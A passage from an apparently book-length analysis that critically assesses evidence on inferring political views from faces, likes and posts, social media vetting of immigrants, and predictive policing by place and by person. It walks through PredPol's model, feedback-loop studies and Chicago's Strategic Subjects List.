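An independent study showed how easily such clues can affect a classifier. Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023), in *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, trained a neural network on photographs of about 3,300 candidates in Danish local elections, using each candidate's party as the label. They had cropped the pictures and, because Danish parties use red and blue, turned them black and white. Heat maps of the areas that most influenced the network still showed that for men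 it was partly relying on shirt collars. After they cropped the men's photographs further to show only the face, the network classified 61% of both men and women correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images* (Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang, 2024) reports the most careful test, carried out on 591 people at an American university. The participants wore black T-shirts, removed their jewellery and make-up, shaved off any facial hair and tied back their hair. They looked straight at the camera with a neutral expression. The researchers statistically removed the effects of age, gender and ethnicity from the participants' scores on a political questionnaire.

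The software's predictions still correlated with those scores at 0.22. When the researchers also gave the model age, gender and ethnicity, the correlation rose to 0.31. A model trained on these photographs also predicted the party of 3,401 American, British and Canadian politicians from their official portraits, with a correlation of 0.13.

This is good evidence against the strongest version of the objection, that grooming, pose and demographics account for the entire signal. Some link between politics and facial appearance seems to remain without them, though the study cannot establish its cause. The team suggests several possible causes, including genes, diet and how other people treat someone with a particular face. The only visible difference they found was that liberals tended to have slightly smaller lower faces.

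But a correlation of 0.22 is weak, accounting for about 5% of the variation in people's political scores. If the software sorted the group into a more liberal half and a less liberal half, it would place about 57 people in 100 correctly. That figure overstates how well it could identify conservatives, because most participants were liberal, probably including many in the less liberal half.

The table puts all these results on the same scale. The last column is calculated from the published figures, except for the Danish result, which Rasmussen and colleagues reported directly.

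| Input | Published result | Correct labels per 100 people in two equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook likes, 2013 | AUC 0.85 | 77 |
| Profile photographs, 2021 | AUC 0.72 | 66 |
| Danish candidates' faces, 2023 | 61% correct | 61 |
| Standardised photographs plus demographics, 2024 | Correlation 0.31 | 60 |
| Standardised photographs, demographics removed, 2024 | Correlation 0.22 | 57 |
| Politicians' portraits, 2024 | Correlation 0.13 | 55 |
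| Tossing a coin | | 50 |

Kosinski and colleagues point out that 0.22 is about as strong as the link between job interviews and later job performance, but too weak to determine any one person's views conclusively. They worry that weak predictions can still have large effects when applied to millions of people, for instance to target political advertising.

Their claim that human judges did about as well as the software deserves more caution. A single judge's ratings correlated at 0.02 with people's real politics, no better than chance. The team's figure of 0.21 for humans comes from averaging eleven judges, and only 145 faces had that many ratings. It was the highest of the fifteen values the team calculated for different numbers of judges. The figures for twelve and thirteen judges, based on even fewer faces, were 0.16 and 0.02.

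The neural networks in these studies are several years old, and newer ones might extract more from a photograph. Kosinski and colleagues expect that larger samples and software designed for the task would do better. But even a better network can only extract information that is in the image, and nobody has shown how much a face reveals about a person's politics.

### What people write

Unlike a face, a post can state a political opinion outright. *Stance detection* means deciding whether a text favours a particular target, opposes it or does neither. This is different from judging the text's tone. "I'm heartbroken that they arrested the mayor" has an unhappy tone, but its writer probably supports the mayor.

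Traditional stance detectors learn from posts that annotators have labelled by their stance towards a particular target. A detector trained on posts about a mayor may need new examples before it can handle posts about a war. A large language model can do the task from a prompt that contains the post, the target and the permitted answers, which makes the target easy to change. It can also process years of someone's posts together.

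The agent that Lermen and colleagues built to identify pseudonymous users started with a profile of stated and inferred facts about each user. But its score does not show that every inferred fact was correct, since an agent can find the right person despite a few wrong guesses about them.

Most difficulties in inferring stance arise when an author is not being literal or is repeating someone else's words. Sarcasm reverses the meaning of a sentence, and someone who quotes a slogan may be condemning it. A news report may reproduce an armed group's entire statement without endorsing any of it. These cases matter more for banned groups than for ordinary politics, because journalists, researchers and opponents all have reason to repeat what the groups say.

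A single accuracy figure can hide such failures. Suppose a test contains 1,000 posts, of which 50 are sarcastic. A model that classifies 92% of the ordinary posts correctly but only 30% of the sarcastic ones still scores 89% overall.

Other languages add problems, especially if a system translates posts into English first. In Turkish, "haklılar" means "they are right", while "haklılarmış" suggests that the speaker heard this from someone else and may doubt it. Translating both as "they are right" makes hearsay look like agreement. A credible test would therefore report results separately for each language and for sarcasm, quotation and news reporting. It would also need labels from the people who wrote the posts, for the same reason that tests of emotion detection do.

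### Preference, sympathy, support and action

Political inference systems often merge four things that require different evidence. *Party preference* is the party someone would vote for. *Sympathy with a cause* is agreement with an aim, such as independence for a region. *Support for an organisation* means backing a particular group, for example by joining it or giving it money. *Willingness to act* is readiness to do something for the cause, which may include violence.

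These do not always occur together or in sequence. Someone can want independence but loathe the group that fights for it, and someone who has never joined a group can carry out an attack alone.

In a hypothetical example, a banned armed group called the Front wants independence for the north of its country. Someone comments "At least the Front gets things done" under a news story about the Front blowing up a power line. The table shows six things the commenter might mean.

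| What the author means | Correct label | Evidence that would help to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| "The main parties ignore the north, so I'm voting for a legal northern party." | Party preference | The author's own account of how they vote |
| "I want independence, but I hate the bombings." | Sympathy with a cause | Other posts about independence and violence |
| "I approve of the Front and send it money." | Support for an organisation | Payments or membership |
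| "I would help with the next attack." | Willingness to act | Plans, purchases or contact with attackers |
| "All it has done is cut off my electricity." (sarcasm) | Opposition to the organisation | The author's other posts, or a power cut at home |
| "This is what my neighbour said." (quotation) | No stance | The rest of the conversation |

A stance detector whose target is "the Front" might return "favours" for all six. That would describe the words fairly, but only the third and fourth authors support the Front or would act for it. Accuracy also depends on the choice of target. For the second author, "favours" would be correct if the target were "independence for the north" but wrong if it were "bombing power lines".

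Likes and faces help even less with the last two categories. The studies of American users and Danish candidates tested models on party or on a liberal-conservative scale. Ranking liberals and conservatives correctly 85% of the time does not show that a model can recognise a member of an armed group. To test that, researchers would need verified members and a comparison group of people who share the members' cause, language and background but reject the organisation. Without that group, a model could do well just by detecting who comes from the north.

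Official policy can also blur these categories. In August 2025, the Trump administration told US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides on green cards and other immigration benefits, to treat certain applicants' "anti-American" views and activity as an "overwhelmingly negative factor". The agency's director, Joseph Edlow, told CBS News that this vetting relies mainly on screening social media. Asked what would count, he referred to events on college campuses and to people "espousing" the ideology of Hamas or another foreign terrorist organisation. A category that covers both views and activity could include a student who criticises American foreign policy and someone who raises money for Hamas. Both might write angry posts about the same war, so an officer would need evidence beyond the posts' tone to tell them apart.

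### Official tests of social media vetting

The United States has tried social media vetting for more than a decade. After a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, 25 senators asked the Department of Homeland Security to expand its checks of visa applicants' social media. The department began a series of pilots, and its internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), reviewed them.

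*DHS' Pilots for Social Media Screening Need Increased Rigor to Ensure Scalability* (DHS OIG, 2017) reports the results of the first pilot, in which USCIS tested whether an automated search tool could find information useful for deciding refugee applications. USCIS counted how many applicants had confirmed, likely or unconfirmed social media accounts, but it had never defined what number would count as success.

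The second pilot began in April 2016 and used a tool from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Applicants voluntarily gave their user names, and USCIS checked the accounts for links to damaging information. The tool often found accounts that did not belong to the applicants, so officers had to check its matches by hand. USCIS concluded that the tool was not viable for automated screening and that manual review was better at identifying accounts. However, it had not set a benchmark for matching, so it could not say how accurate the tool needed to be.

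Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) started a third pilot in August 2016 to screen visa applicants and keep monitoring them afterwards. It chose several metrics but had no plan for using them to judge whether the programme worked. The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General warned that the department was planning to expand social media screening based on pilots that could not show whether it was effective. The department accepted the recommendation to set measurable objectives, and pointed out that neither the government nor private companies had been capable of large-scale screening when the work began.

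These pilots are weak evidence about whether posts reveal allegiance, because they mostly tested whether officials could find the right account, which has to happen before anyone can interpret the posts. A false match can attribute somebody else's opinions to an applicant, and better stance detection would not correct that error.

ICE soon sought software, under its "Extreme Vetting Initiative", to predict whether applicants would contribute to society and whether they intended to commit crimes or terrorist acts. In November 2017, 54 computer scientists and other experts wrote to the acting secretary of homeland security to oppose the plan. They argued that no computational method could reliably or objectively measure such traits. There is no agreed definition of a person who contributes to society, so a developer would have to choose proxies, and these might reflect prejudice. Terrorist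 acts are observable, but they are so rare that a model would have very few examples to learn from. In 2018, ICE dropped its demand for predictive software and decided to rely on human analysts instead.

Human reviewers avoid some of these problems, but public records do not suggest that their work was very productive. According to several internal reviews of social media screening at USCIS, which The Daily Beast obtained for *Obama Team Did Some Extreme Vetting of Muslims Before Trump*, five years of effort had produced little actionable intelligence. ICE circulated success stories from its own programme, but according to a note in the Knight Institute's *ICE Memo Results from CTCEU Re Vetting Initiative* (2018), only one appears to concern an applicant rather than someone who already had a visa.

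The most direct evaluation came later, from the National Counterterrorism Center, which helps screen applicants against intelligence records. The centre assessed the effect of adding applicants' social media identifiers, such as user names, to the vetting process. It found "very little impact on improving the screening accuracy of relevant systems", according to an April 2021 email chain in the Knight Institute's *State Department Rule Requiring Visa Applicants to Register Their Social Media Handles*. In the emails, an intelligence official worried that this wording would reflect badly on the identifiers, and the participants discussed rewriting it.

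That finding concerns how much the identifiers added to information the government already had. It does not show that social media never contains evidence of a threat, and the released material includes no error rates. But how much an input adds is the right measure for deciding whether to collect it from everyone, and officials had a reason to report a larger benefit if they had found one.

This may be partly because the people with the most to hide can leave accounts out. *The U.S. Should Tread Carefully on Social Media Vetting*, an analysis from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, points out that a terrorist may give officials a false or incomplete list, while officials spend their time sorting through honest applicants' accounts. Searching for undeclared accounts runs into the same matching problem as the 2016 pilot.

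Language models have since made reading posts much cheaper, and they can work in many more languages than a small team of officers. This removes one obstacle to screening everyone, but applicants may still not disclose their accounts, and the meaning of a post may still be ambiguous. In 2025, the Department of Homeland Security proposed collecting more data by gathering social media identifiers from more than three million people a year who apply for immigration benefits, and in some circumstances from their relatives, according to an objection by the Brennan Center (2025), a legal research organisation.

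### Measuring loyalty to a party

In July 2022, a state-backed artificial intelligence institute in Hefei, China, announced on social media that it had developed a system to assess how Communist Party members responded to political education. The system was supposed to analyse their facial expressions and brain waves while they studied party material. The institute said the results could help strengthen members' determination to follow the party. It soon deleted the announcement after public criticism.

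The claim made for the system was narrower than the loyalty test that news reports described. Recordings of the brain's electrical activity can give some evidence of whether a person is alert, and a camera can record whether they are looking at the screen. But attention does not establish loyalty, since an attentive reader may disagree with every word and a loyal member may be bored by a speech they have read five times.

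The announcement also did not come with a published study showing that the system could tell loyal members from disloyal ones. Such a study would be very hard to carry out, because the researchers would need a group of members whom they knew to be disloyal. They could not find this group by asking, since members who admit to disloyalty risk punishment. They could use people whom the party had already disciplined, but the system would then learn to recognise those whom officials had caught or suspected. Members who had hidden their disloyalty would be labelled as loyal in the training data.

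## Predicting where crime will occur

In *place-based predictive policing*, police use past crime records to forecast which small areas are most at risk during a coming shift, then send patrols there. These forecasts are easier to check than tests of loyalty, because police can see afterwards whether anyone reported a crime in the area. They also do not require inferring what anyone feels, intends or supports.

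Police records are still an imperfect ground truth because they miss many crimes and misplace others. *Evaluation of the MPS Predictive Policing Trial* (Bryant, Azhar and colleagues, 2015), a study for London's Metropolitan Police, cites research in which police had recorded only 31% of robberies at the right location. The average error was 193 metres, more than the width of the 150-metre boxes that many forecasts use. Victims also often don't know when a crime happened. In the two towns that Bryant and colleagues studied, 64% of thefts from vehicles could have happened in more than one eight-hour shift.

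### Hot spots and aftershocks

The simplest method is *hot-spot mapping*. An analyst divides a city into a grid, counts past crimes in each cell and highlights the cells with the most. It works because crime clusters. In Seattle, half of all reported incidents over 14 years happened on 4.5% of the blocks.

A crime forecast can give recent crimes more weight than old ones. Burglars often return to a street where they have just succeeded, so the Metropolitan Police built a map that gave crimes from the past week three times the weight of crimes 15 to 21 days old.

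PredPol, an American company that renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, sold software that combined both ideas. It borrowed a *self-exciting* model from the study of earthquakes, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another nearby. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, give the formula for the expected rate of crime in cell n at time t:

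λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θωe^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the cell's background rate, which reflects lasting features such as an unguarded car park. The sum adds a boost for each earlier crime in the cell, at time tᵢ. On average, each crime triggers θ more, and ω sets how quickly the boost fades.

Suppose cell A has a background rate of 0.10 burglaries a day and no recent burglaries. Cell B has a background rate of 0.04 but has just had a burglary. If θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.5 per day, the boost to cell B's rate starts at 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 burglaries a day and shrinks by about 39% a day.

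| Days since the burglary in B | Boost in B | Total rate in B | Rate in A | Higher-risk cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.150 | 0.190 | 0.100 | B |
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.131 | 0.100 | B |
| 2 | 0.055 | 0.095 | 0.100 | A |
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.052 | 0.100 | A |

A force that could patrol only one cell would choose B for nearly two days and then switch to A.

The software has to estimate μ, θ and ω from a year of records, which don't show whether an earlier crime triggered a later one. It starts with guessed values and uses them to split each crime between background and aftershock. A second burglary in B after one day would count as 31% background (0.04 / 0.131) and 69% aftershock. The software then re-estimates the three values from these splits, and repeats both steps until the values barely change.

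### Accuracy in Los Angeles and Kent

Mohler and colleagues compared the model with professional crime analysts in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. For each 12-hour shift, the model and an analyst each chose 20 boxes measuring 150 by 150 metres. The table shows how many of the target crimes fell inside boxes that officers had not received.

| Police area | Model | Analyst | Random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
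| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The model beat the analysts everywhere, and both beat chance. But these percentages measure sensitivity, the share of crimes that fell inside the predicted boxes. Precision was much lower. In Southwest, the model marked 40 boxes a day for 117 days, and 46 crimes fell inside them, or about one for every 100 boxes. The analyst's boxes had about one per 230, and random boxes would have had about one per 500.

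The model's main advantage may have been that it kept predicting crime in the same places. In Southwest, 97% of its boxes were in the same place the next day and 62% were still there a month later, whereas the analyst kept only 27% overnight and mostly followed recent crimes. This suggests that the model's predictions depended mainly on the background rate. A hot-spot map of the whole previous year would therefore have been a demanding comparison, but the researchers compared the model's accuracy only with that of maps covering the past three and seven days.

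The researchers had conflicts of interest. Two of the seven had co-founded PredPol, three served on its board of advisors, and the other two worked for the police forces that hosted the trials.

### Whether the patrols reduced crime

An accurate forecast may not reduce crime, since a patrol may deter no one or may push offenders into the next street. Mohler and colleagues tested this in a 510-day field trial across three Los Angeles police divisions. A random draw each day decided whether officers received a map with boxes chosen by the model or by the analyst. Both sets of boxes looked identical.

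On days when officers used the model's boxes, each extra 1,000 minutes of patrol inside them was associated with about one fewer crime in the division. At average patrol levels, that would mean 4.3 fewer crimes a week per division, a reduction of 7.4%. On days when officers used the analyst's boxes, the estimated effect was about half as large and was not statistically significant.

The 7.4% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the trial randomised the boxes but not the time officers spent in them. Officers visited boxes when they had no calls to answer, so they would have had less time for this on days with a lot of crime. That could produce the same pattern even if patrols deterred nobody. The difference between the model and the analyst is also well within chance, at 0.51 crimes per 1,000 minutes with a standard error of about 0.67.

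Comparing crime on the two sets of days avoids the problem with patrol time. In the Foothill division, police recorded 346 target crimes on the 62 days with the model's boxes and 347 on the 62 days with the analyst's. In North Hollywood, the averages were 8.7 crimes a day with the model's boxes and 8.9 with the analyst's. The trial did not establish that the model's patrols prevented more crime than the analysts', though it may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

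The London evaluation pointed to a similar conclusion. Bryant and colleagues, who did not work for a vendor, ran a 12-week test in Reading and Slough of three commercial products and one built by police analysts. The boxes covered less than 1% of each town but contained 8.7 to 17.7% of the target crimes in Reading and 4.0 to 10.1% in Slough, so all four products did much better than random boxes. Most of the success in Reading came from thefts such as pickpocketing in the main shopping area, where a local officer would expect them anyway. No product's boxes contained more than 5% of Reading's burglaries.

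A separate analysis of three London boroughs found a slight fall in crime that was not statistically significant. Many London officers were sceptical of the maps, saying that the boxes either covered places they already knew about or sent them to places where they found little crime.

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) provides the best independent evidence that these patrols prevent crime. It studied an American jurisdiction with over a million people, where police added burglary to the crimes that PredPol used to choose daytime boxes in November 2019. The software kept generating the old boxes after officers stopped seeing them, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers had received with similar boxes that they had not. Sending officers to 1,000 boxes prevented about three serious crimes, with no sign that crime moved to neighbouring areas. It also widened racial gaps in some arrests.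 But the study measured the effect of sending patrols to high-risk places, and a good hot-spot map might have chosen places that worked as well.

Reviews of the wider literature are cautious. *Predictive Policing* (Meijer and Wessels, 2019) found little support for the claimed benefits and, at that time, no empirical evidence for the claimed drawbacks. *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (Lee, Bradford and Posch, 2024) sorted 161 articles by the strength of their evidence. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), Lee still called for rigorous research, particularly randomised trials, to validate place-based models.

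### The Plainfield analysis

The most widely quoted test of Geolitica's accuracy comes from Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. In The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, journalists compared 23,631 of the company's predictions from 2018 with the city's crime reports. Each prediction named a type of crime, a box on the map and a shift of just over 11 hours. Fewer than 100 of the predictions matched a reported crime of the predicted type.

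| Predicted crime | Predictions | Reported crimes | Reported crimes that matched a prediction | Share of predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery or aggravated assault | 5,722 | 139 | 20 | 0.6% |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 116 | 8 | 0.1% |

The journalists left out boxes that officers had visited, because when an officer patrols a box and no crime occurs, the records don't show whether the forecast was wrong or the officer deterred a crime. This would be a serious problem in most cities, but Plainfield's police said they had never used the software to direct patrols. Officers had entered only 129 of the 23,760 boxes during the relevant shifts, apparently by coincidence, and including those boxes made no significant difference.

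Any forecast of a rare event in a small area will usually be wrong, so a success rate below 1% can still be better than chance. The relevant comparison is how often the crime occurs in other boxes of the same size over the same length of time. Plainfield covers about six square miles, enough for roughly 460 boxes of the size used in the analysis. With 139 robberies and aggravated assaults in 297 days, a random box would contain one during about 0.05% of shifts. By this rough calculation, Geolitica's 0.6% was more than ten times better than chance. Its 0.1% for burglary was only two or three times better, and that figure is based on eight burglaries.

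The Markup concluded that the software did slightly better than throwing darts at a map. That seems too harsh for robbery and assault. But random guessing is a weak baseline, and the analysis does not show whether Geolitica would have predicted crime better than a map of the previous year's crimes or an experienced officer. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, a former customer, wrote that many of her officers thought they could make similar predictions themselves. When her department raised such concerns, Geolitica warned that the software might not be very effective in places with little crime.

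Even a forecast ten times better than chance may have little practical value. An officer waiting in Plainfield's robbery and assault boxes would spend nearly 180 entire shifts there for each correct prediction. A brief drive past takes much less time, so the forecasts might still have helped to plan a patrol route. David Guarino, a captain in the department, told The Markup that the money might have been better spent on a mentoring programme for young people. The company was due to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which hired its engineers, said it had not bought the prediction code.

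### Feedback from patrols to records

The Markup (2021) reported that PredPol's model used no data about race, which the company said "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" associated with other systems. But the model learned from police records, which depend partly on where officers look. If officers find more crime wherever the software sends them, the new records make it more likely to send them back.

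Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, simulated predictive policing of drug crime in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because health surveys provide evidence of drug use that doesn't depend on police data. They combined a national survey with a simulated population that matched Oakland's, and estimated that drug use was fairly even across the city. Yet two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest. When Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police data, it repeatedly flagged places that were already over-represented in the data. They then assumed that officers would discover 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed those extra crimes back into it. The algorithm predicted with increasing confidence that most crime would occur in the places it had already flagged.

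This was a simulation, and Oakland's police had turned down the technology, according to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*. Critics also objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime and that people don't always take drugs at home. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, written for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum replied that the argument applies to any model trained on unadjusted police records. She added that the loop would arise even if the survey estimates were wrong.

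That is true if patrols do lead to more recorded crime, but the 20% was an assumption. When The Markup examined arrests in 11 places that used the software, the arrest rate in flagged areas was the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day. This may be because officers often ignored the predictions, as they did in Plainfield.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the problem to a model simple enough to work by hand. An urn contains one ball for each recorded crime, marked with the crime's neighbourhood. Each day an officer draws a ball, visits that neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball with the same mark goes in.

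Suppose that neighbourhoods A and B have equal amounts of crime, and that the officer finds one crime a day in whichever one they patrol. By chance, the records begin with two crimes in A and one in B. The table shows one possible run.

| Day | Records for A | Records for B | Chance of visiting A | Where the officer goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 67% | A |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 75% | A |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 80% | A |
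| 4 | 5 | 1 | 83% | |

The chance of three visits to A in a row is 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5, or 40%. A then has five times as much recorded crime as B, although the neighbourhoods are identical. In other runs B catches up, and across many runs A's average share stays at two-thirds. The initial error therefore does not grow on average, but collecting more data does not reliably correct it, however much is collected.

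If the crime rates differ even slightly, the system sends more and more patrols to one neighbourhood. Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of discovering a crime on a visit to A and an 11% chance in B. A fair split would send 52% of patrols to B. But if B already receives 60% of visits, it will produce 62% of new records, because its higher crime rate and its extra visits both add to the count. Ensign and colleagues prove that the officer eventually goes only to B.

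This drift can take a very long time. If both neighbourhoods started with 100 records, B would need roughly 8,650 before its share reached 60%. The drift is much faster if the software discards old records, as PredPol's did. Ensign and colleagues simulated this using estimated rates of drug use in the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded incidents. One area should have received 57% of the patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days it ended up receiving all of them.

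Reports from victims weaken the loop, because people call the police about a burglary or a stolen car whether or not a patrol is nearby. This matters because PredPol's customers mainly used it for such crimes. When Ensign and colleagues gave victims' reports and officers' discoveries equal weight, the error shrank but did not disappear. By their formula, the first Oakland area would receive about 60% of the patrols instead of the correct 57%, a small distortion compared with 100%.

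The reply depends on the assumption that victims everywhere are equally likely to report a crime. Less than half of violent and property crimes in the United States were reported to the police in 2022, and reporting rates differ between groups. Policing may also change how willing people are to call. The Markup cites a New York study in which neighbourhoods with more police use of force made fewer calls to the city's 311 helpline. If crime reports fell in the same way, they would not be independent of patrols.

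Jabri found that patrols reduced serious crime, so feedback can also lower the next forecast for the same box. She also found suggestive evidence that recorded traffic incidents increased, and a model trained on those records would send officers back to the box. The risk of runaway feedback is therefore greatest for offences that officers discover themselves, such as drug possession.

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that does not require changing the software. If police make 90% of their visits to one of two areas, they should discard 90% of the incidents they discover there before updating the forecast, and 10% of those they discover in the other. In simulations, this brought the forecasts close to the true rates. The correction works only if officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, so it would not account for officers searching people more aggressively in some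 areas than in others.

### From a place to a person

Suppose a box has a 1% chance of a car theft during a shift, similar to the rate of target crimes in the model's Southwest boxes, and 200 people pass through it. If any theft would be committed by one of them acting alone, the chance that a particular passer-by steals a car there is 1% divided by 200, or one in 20,000. Even if the software could predict the theft with certainty, 199 of the 200 people would have nothing to do with it.

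A forecast can therefore give an officer good reason to patrol a street, but almost no reason to stop anyone on it. An officer who treats a person's presence in the forecast area as a sign of criminal intent is making a reverse inference from a location that the person shares with everyone else there. Police forces that want to single out individuals need evidence about them, and some have tried to get it by scoring people instead of places.

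Police can also respond to a forecast by changing the place where crime is predicted. Newark, New Jersey, used *risk terrain modelling*, which identifies physical features associated with crime, and found that many aggravated assaults happened on vacant lots. Community groups turned some city-owned lots into well-lit green spaces, and nobody had to judge the people who used the lots to do this.

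## Predicting which people will offend

A *person-based risk score* ranks individuals by how likely they are to appear in a future crime record, for example by being arrested for violence within 18 months. Prisons, courts and probation services have used such scores for decades. A later section covers the dispute over racial error rates in one of them, the American tool COMPAS. Police forces began scoring people in the wider community much later, and many of these people are neither suspects nor serving a sentence.

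Developers build a score from old records. They choose a past date, gather what the police knew about each person by then, and check whom the police arrested for violence over the following 18 months. They then fit a model to this data to set the weight of each fact. Common inputs are previous arrests, age, violence the person has suffered, and the records of people they associate with.

Suppose the model is a logistic regression, like the one that predicted politics from Facebook likes. It starts at −5, adds 0.4 for each arrest for violence, 0.8 if the person has ever been shot and 0.3 for each murdered associate, and subtracts 0.05 for each year of age above 20. A 20-year-old who has two arrests for violence, has been shot and has one murdered associate scores −3.1, which converts to a 4.3% chance of being arrested for violence. A 40-year-old with none of these scores −6, or 0.25%. The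 20-year-old's risk is 17 times as high, but about 96 out of 100 people with the same score would not be arrested for violence in that period.

None of these inputs measures intention. Being shot or having an associate murdered raises a person's score because of what other people did. A man could get a high score without ever having considered hurting anyone, while someone with no record who is planning a murder would get a low score or none. The outcome, arrest, is also a proxy for offending, because it depends partly on what the police do.

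### Chicago's list of 426 people

In March 2013, the Chicago Police Department gave its district commanders a list of 426 people identified, with the help of a model, as at high risk of gun violence. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated this pilot of the Strategic Subjects List for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation.

The first version of the model, designed at the Illinois Institute of Technology, used only two inputs: a person's first-degree and second-degree links to homicide victims. If police had arrested Carl with Dan, and Dan was later murdered, Carl had a first-degree link. If police had instead arrested Carl with Eve, and Eve with Dan, Carl had a second-degree link. The model counted each person's links over five years, gave recent ones more weight, and raised the risk more steeply as the links added up. For some people with many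 links, it estimated the odds of being murdered at thousands of times the general public's. The designers considered such figures unstable and capped them at "500+".

The model estimated who would be killed, but the department called the people on its list "persons of interest" and let commanders decide what to do about them. Some commanders sent officers to people's homes, and others told officers to make contact if they noticed someone on the list. At a few meetings, senior officers suggested finding ways to detain listed people for longer.

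Victims and perpetrators of gun violence are often the same people, which is a reason to study the two groups together. But someone whose gambling or friendships put him in danger needs different treatment from someone who is threatening his neighbours. The score did not distinguish between these cases, and Saunders and colleagues report that this caused problems for officers.

The table shows how many people in each group were murdered in the year after the list came out. The rates are calculated from the study's counts.

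| Group | People | Murdered within a year | Rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 426 | 3 | 7.0 |
| Not on the list, but linked to a homicide victim | 17,754 | 64 | 3.6 |
| Arrested before, but no such link | 855,527 | 253 | 0.3 |
| No criminal record | about 2 million | 85 | under 0.05 |

People on the list faced a far higher risk than most residents, so the model had some predictive value. But only three of the 426 were murdered that year, out of 405 homicide victims in the city. The rate on the list was about twice the rate among other people with links, although 426 linked people chosen at random would still include three or more victims about one time in five. Most of the list's predictive value may have come from whether a person had any link at all.

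### Did the list prevent violence?

Chicago would not choose people for the list at random, so Saunders and colleagues built a comparison group from people who were not on it. Some people with high scores had been left off, partly because officials used their own judgement and partly because some districts had more high scorers than others. The researchers gave more weight to unlisted people who resembled the listed ones in age, arrests, previous police contact and risk score. After weighting, the comparison group had an effective sample size of about 273 people.

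Being on the list made no significant difference to whether someone was shot or murdered. Homicides in the city fell by about four a month when the list was introduced, but the decline had begun earlier. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the list had been introduced in each of the previous six months, they found falls of 4.1 to 6.3 a month.

The list did affect police behaviour. People on it were about 50% more likely than the matched comparison group to have a recorded contact with officers, and 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The shooting figure comes from only nine arrests in the listed group and five in the comparison group, and it was the only significant difference among the five gun-violence outcomes.

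Saunders and colleagues found little evidence that the list had provoked shootings. Chicago police offered another explanation for the arrests, that officers checked the list for suspects after a shooting. The date of the shooting was known for five of the nine arrests, and one of those shootings had happened before the list came out. If the people arrested were guilty, the list may have helped to solve crimes. But using it this way also makes it harder to test, because more people on the list are likely to be arrested and each arrest looks like a correct prediction. Patrols can have a similar effect when they produce the records that justify more patrols.

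### From 426 people to 399,000

Later versions of Chicago's model predicted whether someone would become a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting, within 18 months. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), the fifth version used eight facts about each person:

- how often someone had shot them
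- how often they had been the victim of an aggravated assault or battery
- their age at their latest arrest
- their arrests for violence
- their arrests for weapons offences
- their arrests for drugs
- any gang affiliation
- whether their involvement in crime was rising or falling

The sixth version dropped drug arrests and gang affiliation. Younger people got higher scores.

The department scored everyone arrested in the previous four years, a total of 399,412 people by July 2018. The model was supposed to predict who would be shot, but it could not score a gunshot victim with no arrests, although it could score a driver arrested for speeding. An arrest raised a person's score even if prosecutors dropped the case or a court acquitted them.

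The developers said that 29% of the 400 people with the highest scores were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That success rate is much higher than the pilot's, but it measures a much broader outcome. It counts victims as well as offenders, so it doesn't show how many of these people shot anyone, and it may include arrests that the list prompted. Neither the department nor RAND evaluated versions two to five. When RAND published its evaluation of the first version, the department announced that it was already using the fifth.

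The department also did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so they did not reflect recent arrests or fall for people who had stayed out of trouble. Many officers misunderstood the scores. One district commander estimated that about 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, but the department's data listed 16% as confirmed members.

Every officer could see the scores, and from March 2015 they appeared in arrest reports. Police and prosecutors could also use them to help decide whom to target for tougher prosecution as repeat offenders. KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* notes that, according to the Chicago Sun-Times, the list included people who had never been charged with a violent crime or illegal gun possession. The department closed the programme on 1 November 2019, shortly after its federal funding ended. The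 models had received $3.8 million in federal grants.

### The limits of predicting individual lives

Chicago's model might have failed because its data were poor or its design too simple. The *Fragile Families Challenge* tested how much predictions of other life outcomes could be improved by better data and more complex models. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues invited researchers to compete to predict these outcomes using data from a long-running study of American children, most of them born to unmarried parents (*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, 2020).

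The competitors received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected between each child's birth and ninth birthday. They also received six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and had to predict the same outcomes for the rest. These included the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether a parent had lost a job. The organisers kept the answers secret and scored entries from 160 teams.

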